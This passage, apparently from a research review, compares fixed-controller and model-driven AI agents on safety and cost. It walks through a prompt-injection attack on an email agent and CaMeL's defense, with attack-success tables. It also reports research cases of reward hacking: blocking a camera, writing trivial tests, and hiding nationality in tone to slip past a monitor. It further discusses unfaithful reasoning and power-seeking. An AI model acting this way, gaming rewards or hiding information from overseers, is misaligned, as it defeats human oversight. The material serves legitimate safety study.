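Limited output means a number, a choice from a short list, or something equally confined. A component limited this way can't output the paperclip script. The limit has to cover messages between components as well as actions in the outside world.

The ban on feedback is the hardest to apply strictly, since people improve nearly every product by seeing how it performs. Drexler's fleet of cars and the Microsoft system that turned successful repairs into fixed workflows both use feedback. They are easier to control than the email loop because each is scored on a bounded task and someone can examine each new version before it goes into use. A person can also be part of a feedback loop. If the shop's owner drops every service that had an unprofitable month and orders variations on the rest, the owner plays the same role as the rule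 that picked the best-selling email.

| Design | What lasts between calls | Form of the output | What selects on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's solver | Nothing | Two whole numbers | Nothing |
| Customs pipeline | The model's settings | Codes, with written arguments | Nothing during use |
| Microsoft's repair workflows | The model's settings and the stored workflows | Actions on a network | Repeated success, with human review |
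| Shop's weekly email | The model's settings and the winning email | Free text to customers | Weekly sales |
| Coding agent that keeps notes | The model's settings and the notes | Any command its tools allow | Test results, if it keeps the changes that pass |

Only the solver has all three properties. The customs pipeline comes close, and its builder could bring it closer by passing only codes and a few fixed product details between stages. Any preference in the model's settings would remain, but one stage could no longer write instructions for the next.

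## What safety benefits have been shown?

Supporters of confined designs expect these agents to be protected against misleading or hostile text, to game their objectives less, to act in ways people can read and correct, and to be less inclined to seek power. The evidence is strong for protection against hostile text, good but narrow for reduced gaming, mixed for readability and almost absent for reduced power-seeking.

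### Keeping hostile text away from the plan

CaMeL, a defense against prompt injection that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps planted instructions away from the model that plans. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts:

- A planning model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted data. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
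- A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and extracts whatever the program asks for, such as a name or an address. It cannot call tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes every tool call. It labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and before each call it checks these labels against written policies.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the inbox and tell him that the meeting is at 3pm. An attacker has sent an email saying that Bob has a new address, which is really the attacker's, and that the agent should forward last month's bank statement there. The planning model writes:

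```
emails = read_inbox()
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", emails)
send_email(address, "The meeting is at 3pm")
```

1. The planning model finishes this program before the agent opens the inbox, so no line forwards a bank statement.
2. The interpreter reads the inbox and labels the emails as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model looks for Bob's address. The attacker's email may fool it, but it can return only an address, which cannot add a line to the program.
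4. It returns the attacker's address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the emails.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the policy for emails. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter refuses the call.

The bank statement is safe whatever the quarantined model outputs, but only the policy protects the message about the meeting. A policy this strict would also block the legitimate message, because Bob's real address would carry the same label. A looser policy could allow untrusted addresses when the message contains nothing private, but the attacker would then learn about the meeting.

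*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves, for a mathematical model of such agents, that changing untrusted data cannot affect any value the system labels as trusted. In its example, a similar email task, an injected prompt cannot alter the email's subject or body, but the recipient's address stays marked as untrusted.

### Results with and without CaMeL

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel software. Researchers run each task both normally and with hostile instructions planted in the data. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a paper on extending CaMeL to groups of agents, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than several simpler defenses, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

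Repeat tests of CaMeL in 2026 confirmed its security but found larger drawbacks. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested it with Qwen3-max on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on AgentDojo with 15 open models, most of them small. Both groups were proposing rival defenses, but their results on how well CaMeL resists attacks agree closely. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 60 tasks that require an agent to change its plan along the way.

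| Test | Successful attacks, no defense | Successful attacks, CaMeL | Tasks solved without attack, no defense | Tasks solved without attack, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| AgentDojo, 15 open models | 16.7% | 0.1% | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| ASB (planted text and false memories), Qwen3-max | 40.2% | 10.4% | 71.5% | 45.3% |
| MCPTox (hostile tool descriptions), Qwen3-max | 38.1% | 12.3% | 67.2% | 44.4% |
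| AgentLAB (attacks spread over many steps), Qwen3-max | 76.3% | 35.2% | 62.4% | 40.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 0% | 53.3% | 0% |

On AgentDojo, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded across the 15 open models, and 17 of those were against a single small model.

CaMeL protects less well against attacks that arrive through inputs it trusts. MCPTox hides instructions in tool descriptions, which a planning model needs to read before it can write a program. Keeping the contents of the inbox away from that model does not help if the attacker wrote the inbox tool's description.

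CaMeL finished none of the AgentDyn tasks with any of the four models tested, so its result there is not evidence of good security, because an agent that does nothing also resists every attack. In these tasks, an agent may have to follow a harmless instruction it finds along the way, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, but CaMeL fixes its program in advance. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so the problem barely affects AgentDojo scores.

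The most useful finding for designers is that a defense is weaker when the model writes its own permissions. Progent, another defense, has the agent's own model write a list of permissions for each task, which code then enforces. In tests by Xu and colleagues, 676 attacks got past Progent, compared with 20 for CaMeL, because the code allows anything on the list, even if the model wrote the list carelessly. Among the Qwen3 models, Progent's failure rate rose from 3.0% for the smallest to 14.2% for the largest. The larger models were easier to hijack, and the permissions they wrote did not make up for it. With CaMeL, people write the policies and the model writes only the program. A bad program usually fails to run, which happened in 68% of runs with one model, so the task is left undone but the user's money is not stolen.

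CapLite leaves the model even less discretion. Code uses each tool's specification to identify the inputs that determine whom or what an action affects. An action that changes anything goes ahead only if the user's request states those inputs, such as the recipient and the amount, or the user confirms them. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded, and the agents solved 28.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than with CaMeL. But hostile text can still influence the wording of a message or of the agent's final answer. Xu and colleagues excluded attacks aimed only at the final answer from their count because CapLite does not defend against them.

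### Training one step at a time

An agent can also go wrong with no attacker present, by finding a way to score well that its designers would not want. This is called reward hacking, and training can teach it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", therefore confines the training process itself.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with its own reward and an overseer's judgment of how useful it will be later:

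- Ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
- MONA: r₁ + a₁

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, γ discounts later rewards, and a₁ is the overseer's approval of the first action. The overseer must give this approval without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

One of the three test environments is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The game ends when the camera sees a box go in, so the designers expect one box. But the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both in. If the intended route takes 10 moves and the trick takes 30, they earn 0.90 and 1.70 points, so ordinary training favors the trick. Under MONA, the move that blocks the camera loses 0.01 points and gets no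 credit for points earned later. Training rewards that move only if the overseer approves of it, and an overseer who wants one box in the hole has no reason to.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the original team's released data. After ordinary training, the agent used the trick in 91.5% of games and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never used the trick and did what the designers intended in 99.9% of games.

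The other two environments used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on tasks with two steps:

- In the coding task, the model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. It earned points for correct tests and for passing them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which raised its score while its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. MONA produced a lower score and better programs.
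- In the loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Ordinary training taught the model to smuggle nationality into the rewritten text. When the researchers changed the nationality on an application and nothing else, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

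These are good experiments, because both methods received the same feedback and the researchers repeated the language-model runs five or ten times. But they built each environment so that cheating would be rewarded, and in the coding task they told the model to write bad code at first so that training had something to improve. The results show that a short horizon can remove the incentive to cheat, but they don't measure how much reward hacking it would prevent in a commercial model.

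The source of the approval mattered a great deal. In one version of the loan task, the researchers had a separate, frozen model make the loan decision and used the outcome as the approval for the rewritten text, and the smuggling came back. Similarly, the shop owner would have to judge each draft of the weekly email before seeing its sales, because approving whichever draft had sold best would restore the original loop.

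MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the coding task, a model could write a program that recognizes the expected test cases and prints their answers. The model also still gains by impressing the overseer, and it misses good strategies that no overseer would recognize in advance, such as the 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, when they thought monitoring could still catch most reward hacking.

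The grid experiment also had an ideal overseer, computed from the correct solution. Heath replaced it with a simple trained classifier. The best agent never used the trick, but it did the right thing in only 11.9% of games. Its training was hundreds of times shorter than the original training. Heath also points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. It is still unclear whether an imperfect overseer can make an agent both honest and useful.

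### Goals and plans in plain text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, writing when GPT-4 was new, argued that "language agents" would make it much less likely that people lose control of advanced AI. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. They expect three advantages:

- Goals in words leave less room for error than numerical scores. Researchers once rewarded an agent for the height of the underside of a red Lego brick, hoping it would put the brick on top of a blue one. It flipped the red brick over instead. A language agent can simply be told to put the red brick on the blue one.
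- Language agents can tell means from ends. An agent trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys when it already had more than it needed, but a language model knows that spare keys are useless.
- People can read the agent's goals and plans. A weaker AI system could also screen them and stop any agent that was planning to gain power.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quantify the safety benefit by adjusting Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the chance that advanced AI, once built, leads to a catastrophe through loss of control. Carlsmith multiplied four probabilities: that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones (0.4), that some systems then seek power (0.65), that this leaves humanity permanently powerless (0.4), and that such an outcome is a catastrophe (0.95). The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide the first and third probabilities by ten and halve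 the second, which gives 0.05%. With milder reductions they get 1.9%. They based the reductions on how persuasive they find their own argument, not on experiments.

Others made a related argument at about the same time, that builders could include avoiding harm and accepting correction among the agent's written goals and have code repeatedly reinsert them into the prompt. They said this would take little extra work because companies were going to build such agents anyway. Even supporters warned that training might teach models to hide information in their text, and that the records would soon be too long for people to read.

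The MONA experiments are a problem for both arguments. The coding model received its task in plain English, but ordinary training still taught it to game the score. Putting a goal in words does not help much if training rewards something else. Developers now train language models heavily with reinforcement learning.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered a model that develops goals of its own. They thought it would not know that its answers were driving an agent, and that to pursue a long plan it would have to leave notes in the agent's memory, which "would not be secret". In today's harnesses, the model is usually told that it is an agent and given a list of its tools. The loan task also shows that readable notes can contain hidden information. The rewritten application for a Welsh teacher cited a "very low debt-to-income ratio", while the one for an English applicant with the same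 finances cited "very little disposable income". A monitor checked the whole text for nationality and found almost nothing to penalize.

The model may not have learned this to evade the monitor. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed the information through tone.

The loan task had a fixed order of steps, and the second step received only the first step's output. This did not help, because the output was free text and information could be hidden in its tone. Using code to copy the applicant's income, expenses and loan amount into a form would have prevented this.

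### Does written reasoning show how a model decided?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and people who monitor them rely on it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls such reasoning faithful if the prompt influences the answer only through the written text, and not through a shortcut that bypasses it.

Suppose the shop's agent writes that it chose supplier A for fast delivery, but it actually prefers whichever supplier is listed first. The owner can test this by reversing the list. If the agent now picks B and cites B's reliability, its stated reasons did not determine its choice. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, describes a test in which researchers instead change the factor that the model gave as decisive and check whether its answer changes as its reasoning implies.

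*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes experiments on whether models' written reasoning is faithful. Studies in 2023 and 2025 showed that models often use a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, and work from 2026 found that they sometimes keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that unfaithful reasoning is also common without planted hints, and that it depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) looks for signs of unfaithful reasoning in the network's internal states, on the hypothesis that they develop differently in such cases.

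Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied to the 2023 result that nobody would give an agent a biased prompt and that they could not reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The later findings weaken both replies. An agent's prompt is also full of accidental hints, such as the order of a list or the tone of a customer's email.

The exception for difficult tasks is encouraging because a model that needs to write out a complicated plan would have trouble hiding it. But the customs model could act on a slight preference for low duties without writing anything down.

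A written plan is a more reliable guide to what an agent will do when code executes it than when a model interprets it. CaMeL's planning model writes a program that an interpreter executes exactly, so the program shows which tools the agent may call and in what order. A plan stored in a language agent's memory doesn't guarantee this, because a model reads it and then chooses what to do.

Nikolaou and colleagues use this property to check a CaMeL program before it runs. One rule is that an agent may not disconnect a computer from the network without the security team's approval. If some path through the program skips the approval, the checker returns that path and the planning model can add the missing step. MENTOR applies similar rules to a company manual, but checks calls one at a time as the agent makes them. Checking the whole program first leaves the agent with nothing to undo if the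 check fails. This method cannot check facts that appear only during the run, and it can reject safe programs because it simplifies loops. It also doesn't explain why the model wrote that program and not another.

### Power-seeking

No published experiment seems to have compared how much the same model seeks power on the same tasks when it runs under a fixed controller and when it chooses its own steps. The theorem about retargetable decision rules gives a reason to expect a difference, but it does not measure any actual agent.

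The closest thing to evidence of reduced power-seeking comes from MONA, a training method. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, when choosing an action, a MONA agent only has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, whereas an ordinarily trained agent also has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. Power is mostly useful later, so MONA should make seeking it less attractive. MONA also eliminated blocking the camera, which is a small act of escaping supervision. But that experiment used a four-by-four grid and compared two training methods rather than two kinds of controller. An overseer might also approve of acquiring more money or access if they think it would help with the task.

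Asking a model whether it would resist being shut down is much easier than running such an experiment, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns against treating the answers as a substitute. A model inside a harness gets longer and more complex inputs than a questionnaire provides, and it is not yet known whether its answers predict its behavior there. Incidents in real use don't show which kind of control is safer either, because nobody reruns the same task under the other kind.

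A proper comparison would have to separate inclination from opportunity. Suppose two versions of the shop's agent learn that the owner will replace them on Friday, and one of the shop's tools can cancel the replacement. If the fixed controller never offers the model that tool, the model cannot use it. That is a safety benefit, but it doesn't show that the model is less inclined to try. To measure inclination, the experimenters would have to offer both versions the tool at the same point and count how often each used it.

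## How much performance does a fixed controller cost?

Performance is easier to compare than power-seeking. Researchers can give one model the same tasks under both kinds of control, then count how many it completes and what it spends. A few groups have done this, and the results depend a good deal on the kind of task.

### Translating COBOL under two kinds of control

Banks and governments still rely on programs in COBOL, an old business language that few programmers now know well. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) tested three language models on translating a standard suite of 382 COBOL programs into Python. The experiment kept the models, prompts, tools and settings the same and changed only whether code or the model controlled the process. Under fixed control, code applied the model's translation, checked it and ran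 the tests in a fixed order, with a limit on retries. Under model-driven control, the model chose which tools to use, how to respond to a failure and when to stop.

| Model | Accuracy, fixed | Accuracy, model-driven | Success rate, fixed | Success rate, model-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.966 | 0.964 | 0.902 | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.910 | 0.937 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 0.961 | 0.958 | 0.872 | 0.906 |

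Fixed control scores 0.002 to 0.005 higher on accuracy, the average share of tests on which the Python program gives the same output as the COBOL original. Model-driven control scores 0.016 to 0.034 higher on success rate, the share of runs that produce a program with no runtime errors and no failed tests. The paper's abstract reports accuracy but not the success rate.

Fixed control can lower the success rate without lowering accuracy, because accuracy is the share of tests passed, while the success rate counts only programs that pass every test. Suppose a program has 100 tests and each kind of control translates it ten times. The model-driven runs produce nine perfect programs and one that passes 64 tests, for an accuracy of 0.964 and a success rate of 0.9. The fixed runs produce eight perfect programs and two that pass 83 tests each, for an accuracy of 0.966 and a success rate of 0.8.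 The real results show a similar tendency, with accuracy in the worst tenth of runs 0.004 to 0.009 higher under fixed control.

It may be better to avoid very bad translations if an engineer is going to finish every one by hand, but the success rate matters more if the programs go straight into use.

These gaps are small enough to need some caution. With one run on each of 382 programs, a success rate of 0.9 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Lwin and Kumar repeated the runs, which reduces the error, but they don't say how often and give no confidence intervals. Still, the gap is in the same direction for all three models. Lwin works at Astrio, which publishes the system's code, but bias toward its fixed pipeline would not have produced these success rates.

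The difference in cost is much larger. Model-driven control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens as fixed control. For programs that read and write files in sequence, a successful translation cost over $140 under model-driven control and about $40 under fixed control. By a rough calculation from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's average success rates, model-driven control would successfully translate 937 of 1,000 such programs for about $131,000, while fixed control would translate 910 for about $36,000. The 27 extra successes would therefore cost about $3,500 each.

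A builder could instead rerun the fixed pipeline on the 90 programs that failed, for about $3,300 in total. The rerun would have to succeed on 27 of them, or 30%, to match the model-driven result. That is plausible if many of the failures were due to chance, but a rerun won't help with programs that fail every time.

Lwin and Kumar blame part of the extra cost on open-ended retries. The same retries may explain the extra successes, since a model that controls the process can keep working on a program that almost passes. The models may well have made mistakes in running the process, but they still finished more programs. This result counts against the strongest version of the argument from Qi and colleagues, who call it a category error to give a probabilistic model jobs such as looping and error handling.

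### A day of machine-learning engineering

The steps of a COBOL translation are easy to write down in advance, but this is much harder for the work studied in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026). An agent gets a data set and a prediction task from a past public competition and has 24 hours to build the best predictor it can. It never sees its score on the hidden test data.

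Many systems for this work put the model inside a hand-written search program. The program keeps a collection of earlier attempts, picks one to improve, prompts the model for a new version and scores it. Search is the outer layer in these systems, whereas the agents in this report confine it to narrow components under a fixed controller. The study therefore tests hand-designed control in general, not that confinement.

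Brilliantov and colleagues changed one thing at a time, mostly using an open model called GLM 5.2:

1. They compared a model that could only reply with code with one that could open files and run commands itself. This made the largest difference of anything they tried.
2. They let written code decide which earlier attempt to build on. It could take the latest, take the best so far, balance good attempts against less explored ones, or start afresh every time. The largest gap between any two of these rules was 2.7 percentile points on the human leaderboard, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 6.6.
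3. They removed the written search and let the model work in one session for the whole 24 hours. This won medals significantly more often than any of the four rules.
4. They added helpers to the single session, or ran three sessions side by side. None of these additions gave a significant improvement. When three sessions could also send one another messages, the medal rate on 14 tasks was 33.3%, compared with 55.7% for one session alone.

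They then compared the single session with four elaborate harnesses that other groups had built for this work, using the same hardware, time limit and models. With every frontier model they tested, the single session matched or beat every harness. With GLM 5.2, the single session won a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best harness. On a second benchmark, made from open research problems, one harness did about as well as the single session. With Kimi K3, that harness beat the best published result on 27.1% of tasks, compared with 26.7% for the single session.

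The exception was the smaller Gemma 4 31B, which did better on average with a tree-search harness than in the single session. The confidence intervals for the two medal rates overlap, so this is only tentative evidence that weaker models still benefit from imposed structure.

The logs show that the models still searched when they worked alone, without the written search. They built one general program for each task and then tried variations on it, much like tuning settings. Late in the run, they began combining several predictors. They also reused their own scoring code, which helped them choose which attempt to submit. The single session lost 1.9 percentile points by not always choosing its best attempt, compared with 6.8 for the rule that started afresh each time.

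Once a model can run such a search well by itself, a builder can no longer justify a written search loop by its effect on the score. A builder who still wants to confine search needs another reason to keep control in code, as with fast planners in robots.

The single session used many tokens because it sent its whole history back to the model at every turn. With GLM 5.2, its model use cost about $12 per run, compared with about $2 for one of the harnesses. But renting the graphics processor costs $24 to $85 a day, so the total bills differ by much less than sixfold. In the COBOL study, by contrast, model use made up the entire estimated cost.

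### Changing the harness around a model

Between July and October 2026, several groups kept the model the same and swapped the whole harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) also ran the same harness again as a control, which most such comparisons leave out. They tested seven models in three coding harnesses. Claude Code and OpenCode are full products, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model little more than a command line.

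On 45 hard bug-fixing tasks, changing the harness flipped the pass/fail result for a median of 13% of tasks across pairs of runs. Rerunning the same harness also flipped 13%, while changing the model flipped 26%. No harness was best across the seven models. On a larger set of tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points.

Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses on the larger set. When the model's reply reached the length limit, OpenCode did not prompt it to continue, and 34 attempts ended that way. This probably explains the gap. With another model, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. A harness's result with one model is therefore a poor guide to its result with another.

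*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for three open models and three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, differences between models 2.7%, and differences between harnesses 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. Harnesses did affect token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

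Liu and Han also found that how much the harness affects cost depends on the model. The most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Simple harnesses aren't always cheaper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent sent the shortest instructions but used the most tokens, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that success rates on 50 tasks differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. Some of the difference in tokens may come from the different ways the harnesses count them.

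Most of this work concerns repairs to existing software. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, also had agents recreate whole programs from scratch. On repairs, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model they tested to 2.7 with the strongest. On whole programs, the pattern reversed, and only the strongest models could make consistent use of OpenCode, the heavier harness. It raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7.

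In one of their examples, an agent had to recreate jq, a tool for processing data, and could experiment with a finished copy. In mini-SWE-agent, it ran 133 experiments without covering the main functions, and its program passed 25% of the tests. In a harness with better tools and specialized helpers, it ran 43 experiments, and its program passed 68%.

In all these harnesses, the model still chooses the next step. The studies measure the effects of prompts, tools, helpers and memory handling, but not of fixed control. A builder therefore cannot infer from the 13% figure that fixing the order of the steps would make as little difference.

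### What the cost depends on

The COBOL pipeline lost little performance because every program needs the same treatment. But even with a written procedure, it can be hard to foresee every case. *AgentOrch* (2026) gave models standard operating procedures and had each model write a complete workflow before it saw any cases. Code then ran the workflow on many cases with no further model calls. Writing the workflow in increments raised its accuracy by about 10 points on average, and revising it after trial runs also helped. But the models tested were still more accurate when they worked step by step with the same procedures and tools. Part of that gap reflects how well models write workflows. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) compared workflows engineered by people with a model-driven loop that had the same tools. It found the workflows fast and effective, and calls the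 loop's extra computation an "agentic tax".

A fixed sequence of steps wastes work when some cases need fewer steps than others. Suppose one question in five needs a second search. For 100 questions, a pipeline that always searches twice runs 200 searches, while an agent that recognizes which questions need the second search runs 120. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) added steps to a simple question-answering pipeline. A second search for every question raised the score from 0.163 to 0.170 on a scale from 0 to 1 and nearly doubled the time. Adding a verification step instead made the results worse. If code can recognize the questions that need a second search, a hard-coded branch avoids the extra searches, but often only a model can recognize them.

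A fixed controller can greatly reduce performance when the next step depends on what the agent reads. CaMeL, for example, finished none of the AgentDyn tasks, where the plan has to change along the way. Repairing research code is similar, because each error message may call for a different response. In *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026), one model got the code of social-science analyses running again noticeably more often inside two coding agents than in a prompt-based workflow, even when the workflow's prompts included the full context.

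How much performance is lost also depends on whether code can check intermediate results. A fixed controller can retry a translation that fails its tests, but without such a check it passes a wrong answer on to the next stage. Lwin and Kumar expect fixed pipelines to lose much of their advantage where checks are weak or missing. A model acting as the controller may flag a suspect result without a formal test, though it may also be mistaken.

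A fixed controller can make a weak model more accurate. *One Step at a Time* (2026) compared giving a model a whole company procedure with giving it one instruction at a time. Ministral 3 8B, a small model, followed the procedure 76% of the time when it had the whole document and 95% when it got single steps. The share of tasks it solved by properly following the procedure rose by 6.5 points, from 61%. The strongest model was accurate without this help. The paper argues that a company may still want fixed control because people can see which step the agent is on. It also notes that a model with only the current step cannot look ahead.

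In simulated driving, too, learned planners have caught up with the rule-based ones that once beat them. As models improve, fixed control adds less accuracy on tasks with known steps, although it may still save money. On tasks without known steps, the advantage of giving models control grows as they improve.

The effect of a fixed controller also depends on whether the work is mostly choosing or writing. The precomputed policies of Vatsa and Eiers helped far more with telecom support than with bug fixing, where most turns consist of writing code. When the work is mostly choosing, code can do most of it, which can greatly reduce token use. In the network-repair system that Malik describes, a run in which agents reason within limits uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens. A mostly fixed workflow that calls a model only to interpret or classify something uses 1,000 to 5,000, and a fully coded one uses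 none.

### What companies had built by 2025

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked people who build agents what they use. They surveyed 306 practitioners between July and October 2025 and interviewed 20 teams. Their main figures come from the interviews and the 86 survey responses about systems in use or in a pilot.

Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which people set the sequence of tasks beforehand. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. A model works freely within each stage but cannot change the stages. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints. That agent ran in an isolated environment, and its work had to pass strict checks before anyone used it.

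In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. These figures measure human supervision rather than fixed control, because a model may choose each step. Other common limits were read-only access to data and restricted interfaces that hid the real system from the agent.

The teams gave reliability as the main reason. Pan and colleagues conclude that organizations "deliberately trade capability for controllability". But many of the teams probably had no precise estimate of how well a model-driven version would have performed. Fifteen of the 20 had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions and monitoring.

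The sample is also limited because many respondents came from the researchers' professional networks or from events about agents, and the interviewed teams had all brought a system to a pilot or real use. Pan and colleagues present the results as evidence of how practitioners approach the problem, not as stable estimates of how common each design is.

### Does competition favor agents?

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that restrained designs would lose out to less restrained ones. A tool AI, in his sense, only gives information, as a route planner does, and a person decides what to do with it, while an agent AI acts by itself. Many people had hoped that tool AI would offer the benefits of advanced AI without the danger.

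Branwen's economic argument is that people slow the system down. Suppose a person's checks take up a share h of the time for each decision, and AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If a person's checks take up half the time of a process, making the rest 10 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.8, and no speedup of the rest can raise that factor above 2. A company therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI gets better.

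This argument has little force against a fixed controller because, unlike a tool AI, it can place an order or run a test without waiting for anyone. Code can also select the next step faster than a language model can. The argument applies in full when a workflow stops for human approval. In 2025 that delay was often acceptable, since 66% of the surveyed systems could take minutes or longer to respond.

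He also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because they can choose what to examine, how long to think and what data to collect. He added a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can give the same answer as the tool when acting doesn't help and do better by acting when it does. The same reasoning applies to fixed control, because a model in charge can follow the written procedure when that works best and depart from it when it doesn't.

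The COBOL success rates and the machine-learning engineering results both fit this argument. But the proof assumes that the agent knows when to follow the procedure, and Branwen notes that the agent would need enough data to learn this. Ministral was given the whole procedure and still departed from it about a quarter of the time. The proof also leaves out the tokens used in deciding. A model that considers its options at every step and then does what the code would have done reaches the same result with more tokens.

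Much of what he expected has since happened. Developers increasingly train language models to use tools, and coding agents that choose their own steps are now a product category. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, the ability to run commands mattered more than any other part of the design. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, a campaign against building superintelligent AI, gives the same commercial explanation, that AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want it.

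Branwen allowed that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there". The 2025 survey fits this, since most teams had chosen structured workflows for control. His essay also cites Drexler's opposite forecast, that narrow tools would win economically. The systems companies had built by 2025 match neither forecast well, because they mostly put the strongest general models available inside narrow workflows.

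Competition can also lead companies to use fixed code, because code needs no tokens. A company that handles thousands of similar cases has a strong reason to replace its agent with code, as Malik's system does. There is reason to keep the model in control if a company's cases keep changing.

The survey closed in October 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. If those teams kept control in code mainly because models made too many mistakes, they should already have loosened their workflows as models improved. Teams that wanted a person to approve each important step would have less reason to change.

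## How do these designs fail, and how can a builder find out first?

A team deciding whether to loosen a workflow needs to know how it is likely to fail. The search may exploit a gap in a rule, or a case may arise that no rule fits. The controller may misread the situation, a limit may be stated but not enforced, or an optimizer may have written the limits. Builders can test for each failure before release, though no test catches every instance.

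### Scoring well without doing the job

Reward hacking can happen during use as well as in training. In early runs of their harness comparison, Liu and Han let coding agents use the web while repairing bugs in public software. The fixes were already online, and the agent fetched the published fix in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. A copied fix passes the tests but doesn't show whether the model can repair software. Liu and Han discarded these runs and cut off all network access except the connection to the model.

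Automated searches for better programs have the same problem. Poudel, Wu and colleagues searched for ways to shrink the intermediate results that a language model stores for each token of its prompt (*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, 2026). A language model edited candidate programs, written code scored them, and the good ones were edited further. When the programs had to discard 88% of the tokens, two of them scored 95.6, compared with 95.7 for discarding nothing.

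That result was suspiciously good. An edit had removed the few characters of code that cut the token list to the permitted length, so both programs kept every token. The evaluator had never checked the length. With that check added, the repaired programs scored 68.2 and 27.0.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) calls such exploits a frequent failure of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for this kind of search. The study followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments. In one, the system created a new type of list and redefined "length" for it. An automated critic reviewed each experiment beforehand and caught many common loopholes, but others emerged during the search.

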